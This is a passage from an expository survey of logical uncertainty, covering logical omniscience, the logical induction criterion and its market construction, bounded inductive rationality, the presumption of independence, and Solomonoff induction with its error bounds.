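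P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(D),

so it is at least as sure of D as it is of the basic arithmetic in A₁. The 0.8 is no longer allowed. If we drop the requirement, we have to permit an agent to find "it is sunny and windy" more probable than "it is sunny".

Impossible worlds, which Hintikka proposed adding to an agent's possibilities in 1975, have the same problem. Such a world could contain the axioms of arithmetic without D, but Skipper and Bjerring point out that it must then violate at least one easy step from the axioms to D. A rule against violating easy steps would therefore exclude it. Adopting a weaker logic doesn't help either, because the agent would then have to be omniscient about that logic.

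### Counting steps

Skipper and Bjerring therefore place no restrictions on impossible worlds and describe logical skill as an ability to change one's mind. They give each agent a number n, and a sentence is within the agent's reach if it can derive that sentence in at most n inference steps. This relation is not transitive. An agent with n = 1 can get from "(A and B) and (A and B)" to "A and B", and from "A and B" to A, but it cannot get from the first to the last in one step.

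Suppose a calculation of the digit takes 10,000 steps. An agent that is certain of the axioms can start by giving D a probability of 0.8. If n is 10,000, it can finish the calculation and become certain of D, but if n is 100, it cannot finish. This approach gives up the idea that rationality constrains an agent's probabilities at each moment, but it keeps the difference between a beginner and an expert.

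In the basic model, reasoning adds sentences to an impossible world but never removes any, and the worlds keep their probabilities. This has an odd consequence for the first agent, which initially gave a total probability of 0.2 to worlds containing the negation of D. After the calculation those worlds also contain D, so the agent gives D probability 1 and its negation 0.2. A further rule could discard worlds once they contain an explicit contradiction. The model also has no rule against the second agent betting before it has calculated anything.

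### Fragments of one mind

Elga and Rayo instead give up the assumption that an agent has a single set of probabilities. In their example, two people can both spell "dreamt", but when shown four blanks followed by MT, one fills in the word at once and the other is stuck. Both have the information, but the second can't access it for this task. They describe an agent by a table with a row for each kind of situation and a coherent set of probabilities in each row. The agent should act on the probabilities in the row that applies to its situation.

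An agent who understands "and", "or" and "not" must respect the simple logical links among the sentences it is attending to, but only in that row. Suppose someone offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence implies that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both, so it cannot be true. At first Watson attends only to the whole sentence, and he may reasonably think it could be true. As he examines it part by part, each step makes a little more logical information available in all the rows, until the sentence has probability 0 in every row and he declines the bet. An agent working out a digit of π would move from probability 0.8 to 1 in a similar way.

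Even this limited requirement can be too strict. Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player who attends to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". The theory requires the player to immediately assign "ace or heart" a probability of exactly 16/52, although many sensible players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo accept this as a flaw in their simple model and expect that no concise definition will capture what is obvious to people.

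### What is there to explain?

The idea of fragments goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. Stalnaker also questioned the starting point of the debate, and Schwarz takes up his point in *Logical omniscience*. We observe people saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", accusing a cashier of shortchanging them when the change was right, or making terrible moves at chess. We don't observe them giving a theorem a probability below 1, because such probabilities belong to a theory.

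Such remarks may not mean what they seem to mean. Schwarz imagines someone in a T-shirt who knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so he is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale, not about the weather. Similarly, a person who is unsure whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces may not know what "dodecahedron" means.

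Schwarz does not think this explains the hard cases. A poor chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves knows how every piece can move but has not put the facts together. He doubts that the player believes in an impossible situation in which the move is safe, since it is hard to say what that situation would be like. Fragments seem to him closer to the truth but still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. He wants a theory of how agents store and retrieve information, but he is not sure that a simple one exists.

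Still, the betting case shows why probabilities are hard to avoid. If an agent buys tickets on D at 75 cents and refuses them at 85, a probability of about 0.8 explains this behaviour. Poor access to stored information explains why the agent does not pay the full dollar, but not why it stops near 80 cents.

### When thinking is worth its price

Pettigrew's rule for learning is to delete the worlds that reasoning has ruled out and scale up the weights of the rest. The rule works even if no sentence available to the agent expresses what it learned. Suppose an agent gives 0.1 to "the digit is 0", 0.1 to "the digit is 1" and 0.15 to "the digit is 0 or 1", because it has not noticed that a digit cannot be both. These numbers imply a weight of 0.05 on both being true. When the agent notices, it follows the rule by deleting that weight and dividing the others by 0.95, which leaves about 0.053 for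 each digit and 0.105 for the pair. A sensible person would probably keep 0.1 for each digit and raise the pair to 0.2, but an agent that planned to do so would be open to a Dutch book made up of bets placed at different times. Pettigrew's rule prevents this inconsistency between earlier and later bets, but it can preserve the effects of an early mistake.

Pettigrew also considers whether an agent must still be omniscient about whatever is true in all the worlds it has left open. He replies that an agent cannot rule out every world in which a sentence is false without realising it has done so. This seems doubtful, because someone may check each line of a long calculation on a different day and never put the lines together. If each check rules out the worlds that violate that line, D is true in all the worlds that remain, and the rule requires the person to be certain of it. Schwarz's chess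 player is in much the same position.

To explain why anyone should bother to reason, Pettigrew uses a theorem that Good published in 1967. Before a decision, an agent expects to do at least as well by getting free information first, and better if the information might change its choice. Thinking is not free, but the theorem gives a price. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if D is true costs 70 cents. With a probability of 0.8, the first agent expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. If it calculates the digit first, it will buy only a winning ticket, and it expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 cents. The calculation is worth up to 14 cents. If it costs less than that, an agent that skips it is being irrational, and if it costs more, Savage was right to call it wasteful. (The agent also has to estimate these amounts, which takes thought, and Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this threatens a regress.)

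The same calculation gives a strange result for the second agent. Offered a 70-cent ticket on the digit being a 7, it expects to gain 29 cents by buying at once and 29.7 cents by working out the digit first. Checking adds only 0.7 cents because the agent is already so confident, which means the incentive to think is weakest for an agent that is confident without any basis.

If an agent can calculate instantly and without using any resources, Good's theorem supports working out every logical truth that could improve its choices. A parallel result for accuracy extends this to truths that affect no choice. Pettigrew concludes that such an agent should be logically omniscient. Observation would still use resources, so the agent need not know every fact about the world.

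None of these proposals gives a reason to reject 0.99 for a 7 before the agent calculates, provided the other nine digits share the remaining 0.01. The obvious objection is that only 95 of the 999 preceding decimal digits are 7s, and the agent knows nothing that makes this digit special. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore add a separate requirement that a reasoner with no quick way to find distant digits of π should give each one about a 10% chance of being a 7. They note that methods that relax coherence until a proof is found leave open what to believe before then. They derive the 10% by requiring that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at the agent's changing probabilities, a condition that allows for limited computation.

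## Logical induction and other computable substitutes

An agent may assign probability 0.99 to the 1,000th decimal digit of π being a 7 without having calculated it, and a bookmaker who doesn't know the digit either can't exploit this. But suppose the agent does the same for every distant digit, and pays 99 cents each for tickets that return $1 if the digit is a 7. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the seller keeps about 89 cents per ticket without knowing any particular digit. *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, uses this idea to define a standard of good reasoning. The standard is that no efficient betting strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from the agent's changing probabilities. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of probabilities that meets this standard, and the paper gives a program that produces one.

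### A market in sentences

The agent learns from a deductive process, which is a program that outputs a growing list of sentences. Let Dₙ be the finite list it has produced by day n. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a step of the calculation, and later days may take far more computing time.

On day n the agent also gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell shares at its own prices, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75.

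A trader is a program that takes the prices up to and including today's as input and outputs orders to buy and sell. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ is 10 cents cheaper, the trader buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ". The two shares always have the same value, so it gains one cent.

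The size of an order must vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule there might be no suitable prices, as the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" shows. A trader should buy if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell otherwise, because it is then false. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling trades at every price, but if its orders shrink smoothly to zero between the two, there is a price at which it makes no trade. The box that reads the agent's forecast and applies a sharp threshold caused the same problem, and blurring the threshold solved it in the same way.

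### What it means to exploit a market

Here, a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. A plausible world may still contradict arithmetic in ways the deductive process has not yet revealed.

A trader's cash and shares have a definite total value in each world. Let Tᵢ stand for its trades on day i, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the value in world W of everything it has accumulated by day n. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

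{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100, the trader could be down by as much as $49.50 before then, because worlds in which the sentence is false are still plausible. From day 100 on, each of the trader's shares is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader exploits the market by gaining another 50 cents a day without end.

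The lower bound excludes gamblers who double their stake after every loss. They eventually win if they can keep betting, but their possible losses before then have no limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

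This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books, which an agent could violate by not knowing a single fact that a bookmaker knew. A trader with the 1,000th digit of π written into its code can make only a limited amount of money from a logical inductor before the inductor's prices reflect that digit.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

The program in *Logical Induction* sets its prices for each day as follows:

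1. It lists the traders. No program can tell in general which programs are efficient, so it pairs every program with every possible time limit of the right kind and cuts the program off when the limit runs out. One more trader joins the market each day.
2. It caps their budgets. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader that reduces its orders whenever it might otherwise lose more than $b in some plausible world.
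3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the orders of copy (k, b) have weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that such prices exist. Given any prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade, one can raise the price of each sentence it would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell by the size of the order, stopping at $0 and $1. This rule turns one list of prices into another and is continuous, so by the theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The program looks for fractions close enough to such a list.

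Over all days the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. Suppose that trader k exploits the market and that its possible losses never exceed $b. Its copy with budget b never reaches the cap, so its possible gains have no limit, even when multiplied by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The weighted losses of all the other copies total at most $2, so the combined trader's possible gains would have no limit either. This contradicts the maximum of $1, so no efficient trader exploits these prices.

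### What the prices approach

Garrabrant and his co-authors designed the program to be computable and hard to exploit, and they derive its other properties from the criterion. They prove many of these properties by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

Every price converges, so the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ) as n grows

exists for every sentence φ. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, for a profit of at least 20 cents per cycle.

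The limiting probabilities are coherent. In particular, P∞(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ, because if the theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could earn 5 cents a day by buying a share each day once the deductive process had listed it.

The agent never approaches certainty about a sentence that its axioms leave undecided. For such a sentence

0 < P∞(φ) < 1.

The trader that guarantees this buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends at most $1 in total. If the price fell to zero, the trader would own more and more shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

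If ZFC is consistent and the deductive process lists its theorems, the limiting probability that the 215-state machine never halts is therefore below 1, even though the limiting probability that it has not halted after n steps is 1 for every n. This violates the Gaifman condition, as any coherent limit of a computable process must.

Some people would count this as a failure. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) quotes an example from Gödel, the claim that for every n there is a digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of π. Gödel wrote that the probability of this claim converges to 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. The philosopher George Boolos wondered for which n the probability would exceed 0.999. A logical inductor converges to 1 on Gödel's claim only if its axioms prove the claim, and the theory doesn't give the n Boolos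 asked for.

MacFie also objects to bets on sentences that may have neither a proof nor a refutation, since such bets might never pay out. The definition of exploitation avoids this problem by counting what a trader's shares would be worth in worlds that remain plausible. That seems reasonable for "φ or ψ", where the trader has made a profit in every plausible world. It is less convincing for the trader that buys shares in an undecided sentence at ever lower prices, because that trader gets rich only in worlds that nobody can confirm. An agent that ignored these unconfirmed profits could give an undecided sentence probability 0 and never have to pay anyone.

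### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Probabilities that converge to a coherent limit can still be unreasonable at finite stages. A logical inductor differs from other methods in how it assigns probabilities to sentences that have not yet been proved.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general, and its running time grows so fast that the deductive process needs 10ⁿ days to check the n-th output. Let φₙ be the sentence "the n-th output is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is easy to write down and very hard to prove. A trader could buy a share in φₙ whenever the price was below 95 cents on day n, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and start again. So from some day on, the price of φₙ on day n is always above 95 cents, long before the proof arrives. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1. In general, if φ₁, φ₂, …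 is any efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1.

*Logical Induction* compares this with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Only one of the three sentences "the n-th output is 0", "the n-th output is 1" and "the n-th output is 2" is true, and the agent may have no idea which. Even so, their prices on day n approach a total of $1 as n grows, because a trader could otherwise profit by buying or selling one share of each whenever the total was wrong.

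Logical inductors are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms decide, and look only at those whose price on day n lies between a and b. If the price falls in this range infinitely often, and the proportion of true sentences among them settles down to a limit, then

a ≤ limiting proportion of true sentences ≤ b.

(The exact theorem gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range, so that a trader can act on it continuously.)

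The proportion does not always converge. Suppose the sentences come in runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each run are all true or all false, depending on whether a very distant digit of π, a different one for each run, is even. A sensible agent that can't calculate the digit gives each sentence a probability of 0.5. After a run of a billion true sentences, almost all the sentences it gave 0.5 have turned out to be true, though it did nothing wrong. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion returns close to the stated range again and again.

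### Distant digits of π

Let φₙ be the sentence "the 10ⁿth decimal digit of π is a 7". The sentence is quick to write down, but every known way of finding the digit takes at least about 10ⁿ steps, far more than an efficient trader can take on day n. The deductive process will eventually find the digit.

Assume that efficient traders can't predict these digits at all. This means that however a trader chooses its days, using any efficient method and the history of prices, about one in ten of the chosen digits is a 7. More exactly, let wᵢ be a weight between 0 and 1 that the method gives to day i, with an infinite total, and let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. Then for every such method

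(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → 1/10.

Suppose the price of φₙ on day n was above 11 cents infinitely often. A trader could sell a share on such days, and make new bets only when enough of its old ones had been settled, to keep its possible losses limited. For every 1,000 shares it would receive at least $110 and eventually pay out about $100. Its profits would have no limit, so this can't happen in a market that satisfies the criterion. By the same reasoning, the price can't be below 9 cents infinitely often, since a trader would buy. Narrower margins around 10 cents make the argument slower but don't change it, so

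Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/10.

Until the deductive process calculates a particular digit, the agent treats that digit much like the roll of a ten-sided die, although it isn't random. Once the process calculates the digit, the price of a sentence about its value moves to $0 or $1.

Nobody has proved the assumption. Mathematicians have not even shown that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π in the long run. If there is an efficient way to predict the digits, some trader uses it, and the prices have to reflect it.

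An agent that gives 0.99 to a 7 at every one of these positions therefore fails the criterion, but an agent that does so only for the 1,000th digit may pass. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one even if we change its prices arbitrarily on any finite number of days, so the criterion applies to an agent's habits of reasoning and not to any single belief.

### Coherent only in the limit

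A program can compute a logical inductor's prices Pₙ for each day n, and these prices converge to a coherent probability P∞. No program can compute P∞ or any other coherent probability. There is also no computable rule for the speed of convergence, for this program or any other that approaches a coherent probability.

On any particular day the prices are incoherent. The program gives a positive price to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems still have a price of $0. The prices can also contain simple errors. In the paper's hypothetical example, the agent gives 0.12 to "φ and ψ" on day 17 but only 0.01 to ψ, so the usual formula for conditional probability would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ.

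Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical induction, and their objection to limit-computable probabilities applies to it only in part, because theorems such as Pₙ(φₙ) → 1/10 concern the prices on each day as well as their final limits. The objection still applies to the day on which the good behaviour begins, because the theorems prove that this day exists but give no useful bound on how late it is. The prices before that day can be nonsense, so an agent that has to accept or refuse a ticket by noon can't tell whether to trust the prices it has by then.

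Running time is another obstacle. To cap a trader's budget, the program has to check every plausible assignment of true and false to the sentences it has traded, which takes exponential time, like filling in a truth table. It then searches for suitable prices by brute force. "Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical" and adds that the program cannot choose which questions to spend computing time on. Allowing only faster traders would reduce the running time but leave more patterns undetected.

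Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, identify two further gaps. The theory sets no upper bounds on what a reasoner with limited resources can do, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner needs for a given task. Critch, who also co-wrote *Logical Induction*, and Krueger would like a theory of bounded reasoning that could predict the results of machine-learning experiments well enough to make some of them unnecessary. Logical induction is a long way from that because it describes what a reasoner will achieve eventually, whereas predictions about a real system need to specify what it can and can't do with a certain amount of computation.

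### Scoring a method on many problems

MacFie avoids undecided sentences by considering only problems that a program can solve, given enough time. An agent has a "plausibility function", which assigns each instance of the problem a number between 0 and 1. If a distribution specifies how often each instance comes up, one can calculate the function's average penalty and look for the best function that runs within a time limit.

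Suppose a function estimates the probability that a randomly chosen distant digit of π is a 7, and its penalty is the squared distance between its estimate and the truth (1 if the digit is a 7, 0 otherwise). If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a function that always outputs 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. One that always outputs 0.99 has an average penalty of about 0.88.

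MacFie points out that the method makes no sense for a single question. The best answer to one yes-or-no question is its truth value, and some very short program outputs that value without working it out. The question therefore has to be placed in a larger family, with a probability distribution over that family, and both choices are partly arbitrary and can change the result. So this approach can't show that a single probability of 0.99 is wrong either. Its advantage over logical induction is that one can measure performance at a fixed problem size, not only in the limit.

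### Testing promises about rewards

Neither approach specifies how an agent should act, for example when programs have to decide whether to cooperate with each other. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that FairBot and its variants with limited computing time distinguish only between statements they have proved and those they have not, and presents logical induction as one way to handle uncertainty about the unproved statements.

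*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from decisions instead of sentences. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. A hypothesis is an efficient method that recommends an option in each problem and promises a certain reward for it. The agent also estimates the reward from its own choice, and must not overestimate on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must repeatedly test it by following its advice. It may ignore the hypothesis the rest of the time only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises.

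Suppose that each day the agent must decide whether to pay 15 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends buying and promises a profit of 85 cents. In the tests it loses an average of 5 cents per ticket, so the agent may reject it. Another hypothesis recommends refusing and promises no profit, which is what the agent gets. If the ticket cost 5 cents, a hypothesis that recommended buying and promised an average profit of 5 cents would be accurate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* proves that such agents learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward, which is 10 cents for this ticket.

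The approach also works in surroundings that react to the agent. Suppose the agent faces the box that reads its entry and prints the opposite bit, and can either bet on its entry or decline. Every hypothesis that recommends a bet and predicts a win fails its tests, so the agent learns to decline without ever having to assign a correct probability to the bit that follows its entry.

When several of these agents play a game with each other repeatedly, their behaviour can settle in many ways. The paper proves a "folk theorem", the usual name in game theory for a result that a wide range of outcomes can be stable in repeated play. The theory therefore seldom predicts a single outcome.

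These guarantees again concern the long run, because they depend on repeated tests. An agent can test a hypothesis about 15-cent tickets a thousand times at little cost, but it can't do the same with advice about a decision that it will face only once or that might destroy it.

### Estimating by presumed independence

Mathematicians often estimate a quantity they can't calculate by assuming that two things are independent unless they know of a connection. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied this practice in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). A standard example is estimating the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13.

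Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing this probability over all n up to 100 million gives an estimate of about 333,500 such pairs, but the true count is 440,312.

The estimate is too low because the two events are connected. Large primes are odd, and if n is odd, so is n + 2. Under independence both would be odd a quarter of the time, but in fact they are both odd half the time, so the estimate has to be doubled. The number 3 has the opposite effect. Under independence, neither n nor n + 2 would be a multiple of 3 in 4/9 of cases, but the real share is 1/3, because n has to leave a remainder of 2. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. In general, a prime p greater than 2 contributes the factor

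(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

For p = 5 this is 15/16. Together with the doubling, the factors for all primes multiply to about 1.32, and the corrected estimate is about 440,370 pairs, within 60 of the true count. The estimate grows without limit as the range grows, which suggests there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

A new argument can overturn such an estimate, but not a correct proof. The same reasoning about n, n + 2 and n + 4 at first predicts infinitely many triples of primes. But one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3, so the only triple is 3, 5, 7.

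Christiano, Neyman and Xu ask for an algorithm that does this in general. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments that point out connections, and return a best estimate in light of those arguments. They describe methods that work for some kinds of calculation but leave the general case open.

Unlike a logical inductor, such an estimator would answer one particular question after a modest amount of work, but there would be no theorem that its answers become good in the long run. If the agent knows no argument that connects the 1,000th digit of π to the number 7, it should presume that there is no connection and answer 1/10. Anyone who accepts the presumption of independence as a rule of reasoning therefore has a reason to reject 0.99 before anyone has calculated the digit.

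### Learning from theorems and from observations

A logical inductor learns from the sentences that its deductive process lists. So far these have been theorems, which the agent can obtain by calculation alone, but they can also include reports of observations.

Suppose we add to the language of PA the sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, where bₙ stands for "the sealed box prints a 1 at second n". If the agent knows nothing about the box, its axioms neither prove nor refute b₁, so the limiting probability of b₁ lies strictly between 0 and 1. To add an observation ψ, the agent can replace each price with a conditional one,

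Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ),

with an upper limit of 1. *Logical Induction* proves that the new prices form a logical inductor for the old axioms together with ψ, so all the theorems still hold. It also proves that the limiting probability of any finite printout is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff prior gives it. A logical inductor can therefore learn from data as well as from proofs.

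(The paper requires the deductive process to be a program, so bits from a radioactive source don't quite fit its theorems. Its authors mention that one can construct a logical inductor that receives one random bit a day, but they don't pursue it.)

If the agent knows how the box works but not which of the sixteen seeds it contains, the deductive process will eventually list the complete output for every seed, and the sixteen probabilities will approach a total of 1. Once the agent adds some observed bits to its axioms, the probabilities of the seeds that don't fit them approach 0. Without observed bits, every seed remains consistent with the axioms and keeps a limiting probability above 0, however long the agent proves theorems.

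## Solomonoff induction as the ideal prior

An agent that doesn't know which program the sealed box runs still needs a prior over everything the box might print. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable possibility, and predicting with it is called Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction has finite total error whenever a computable process generates the data, but no computer can carry it out.

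### Programs written by coin tosses

The definition uses a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine reads its program one bit at a time from one tape and writes its output one bit at a time on another, and it cannot move backwards on either. Suppose a fair coin decides every bit of the program. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the machine's output then begins with the string x. A particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

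M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum includes programs that never stop printing. It includes a program only if the machine needs every bit of it to print x, because otherwise the same program would be counted again with every possible string of unneeded bits added to the end.

Short programs get more weight than long ones, even though the coin is equally likely to produce either bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this by supposing that the box's program has at most 100 bits and giving each of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits the same weight. A given 10-bit program appears at the start of 2⁹⁰ of these strings, and the machine ignores whatever follows it, so the program's total weight is 2⁹⁰/2¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as reconciling Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation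 that fits the facts, with William of Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

A toy machine shows how the prior makes predictions. It understands only four kinds of program:

- 0 followed by any other bits copies those bits to the output.
- 10 prints 0s forever.
- 110 prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever.
- 111 prints 1s forever.

Suppose the box has printed 0000. The program 10 prints this, with weight 1/4, and so does the copying program 00000, with weight 1/32, so M(0000) = 9/32. In the same way, M(00000) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the ratio

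M(0 | 0000) = M(00000) / M(0000) = 17/18.

Solomonoff induction uses ordinary Bayesian updating. Each new bit eliminates the programs that would have printed something else, and the remaining programs share the probability in proportion to their weights. After ten 0s, the probability that the next bit is also 0 is 1025/1026.

Half of all random tapes begin with a 0, and on those the machine copies coin tosses. Together, these copying programs give the hypothesis that the box prints fair coin tosses a weight of 1/2. A universal machine can also turn random bits into any other computable kind of chance, so the prior covers random processes although each program is deterministic.

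### The mixture and its guarantee

The same prior has a second form in which the random processes appear openly. Let ν stand for any computable way of generating data, so that ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. Let K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, be the length of the shortest program that computes these probabilities. The universal mixture is

ξ(x) = the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x) over all ν.

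The exact definition also includes processes whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, and it encodes programs so that the weights total at most 1. Rathmanner and Hutter report that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor.

Let μ be the process that really generates the data. It is one of the processes in the mixture, and no term in the sum is negative, so

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every x.

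This property is called dominance. Whatever the box prints, the mixture gave it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that someone who knew μ would have given it. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives a limit on the prediction errors from this fact alone. For a box that prints bits, the steps are:

1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the printout x is.
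2. The probability of a printout is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm is therefore a sum with one term for each bit.
3. Let pₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let qₜ be the probability that the mixture gives it. The expected value of the term for bit t is at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)².

Adding up all the bits gives

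expected total of (pₜ − qₜ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ).

Hutter's total includes the squared errors for both values of each bit, so his bound is K(μ) ln 2, twice the bound for one value. The bound for M is the bound for ξ plus a constant that depends on the machine but not on μ.

The total stays finite even if the box runs forever, so the predictions must approach the true probabilities. If the shortest description of μ has 1,000 bits, for example, the expected total is at most 347. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is below 34,700, however long the box runs.

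The bound is simpler when μ is deterministic. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives an upper limit of K(μ) ln 2 on the sum, over all bits, of one minus the probability the mixture assigned to the correct bit. The mixture's total log loss, the sum of −ln of those same probabilities, is also at most K(μ) ln 2, and this limits the number of wrong guesses. Each time an agent bets on the likelier bit and loses, the mixture gave the correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least ln 2 to the log loss. The agent therefore makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses, or 1,000 for a 1,000-bit description.

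The guarantee assumes that μ is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, since every known physical system seems to follow computable laws. M can still predict well if the assumption fails slightly. If the true chance of a click is an uncomputable number, M still does almost as well as any computable predictor, and some computable predictors learn the chance from the data. But if the box printed, for each program in turn, whether that program halts, no computable process would generate its output and the guarantee would not apply.

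The theorem also doesn't limit when the errors occur. A program that prints a trillion 0s and then the digits of π is short, so the agent's errors may come after a trillion correct predictions. The prior M allows for such surprises. After n 1s in a row, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A 0 is therefore slightly more likely after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers turn up more often in the world, and they add that the probability is negligible in both cases.

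Unlike a prior of independent coin tosses, M can learn general rules. It gives "every bit is a 1" a positive probability from the start because some program prints 1s forever. As the 1s accumulate, the probability that all later bits are 1s approaches 1. A new scientific theory is likewise in the mixture before anyone thinks of it. Its prior weight depends only on its complexity. Writing the known data into a theory makes it more complex, so the theory gains little by fitting them.

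### The choice of machine

The prior depends on the machine that runs the programs. Suppose we change the toy machine so that the program 10 prints four 0s and then 1s forever. The probability that a 1 follows 0000 is then 17/18, which was the probability of another 0 on the old machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) makes the same point about universal machines. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that prints endless 0s is shorter than any program that switches to 1s after ten 0s, but we can design a language in which a program that switches is shorter. Unless we have a reason to prefer the ordinary language, the prior gives us no reason to expect another 0.

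The difference between two universal machines has a limit, because each can imitate the other. If machine U needs an interpreter of c bits to run the programs of machine V, then every program for V has a counterpart for U that is c bits longer, and

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

In the deterministic case, an agent with the "wrong" machine makes at most c more wrong guesses than the other machine's bound allows. Neth explains that any two Solomonoff priors almost surely converge to the same predictions as data accumulate. This gives some assurance to an agent with a long printout, but none to an agent that has seen only ten bits, because c may be in the thousands.

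Hutter also proves that no predictor does at least as well as the mixture on every process in it and better on at least one. Mixtures with quite different positive weights have the same property, so Solomonoff's prior does not supply the uniquely right probability for the next bit. It is ideal in its breadth, because it learns to predict any computable process with a total prediction error at most proportional to that process's complexity.

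### Every program's output

Solomonoff's prior has logical omniscience built in. M(x) depends on what every program prints, however long the program takes. A program that needs a century for each bit gets the same weight as a program of the same length that needs a microsecond.

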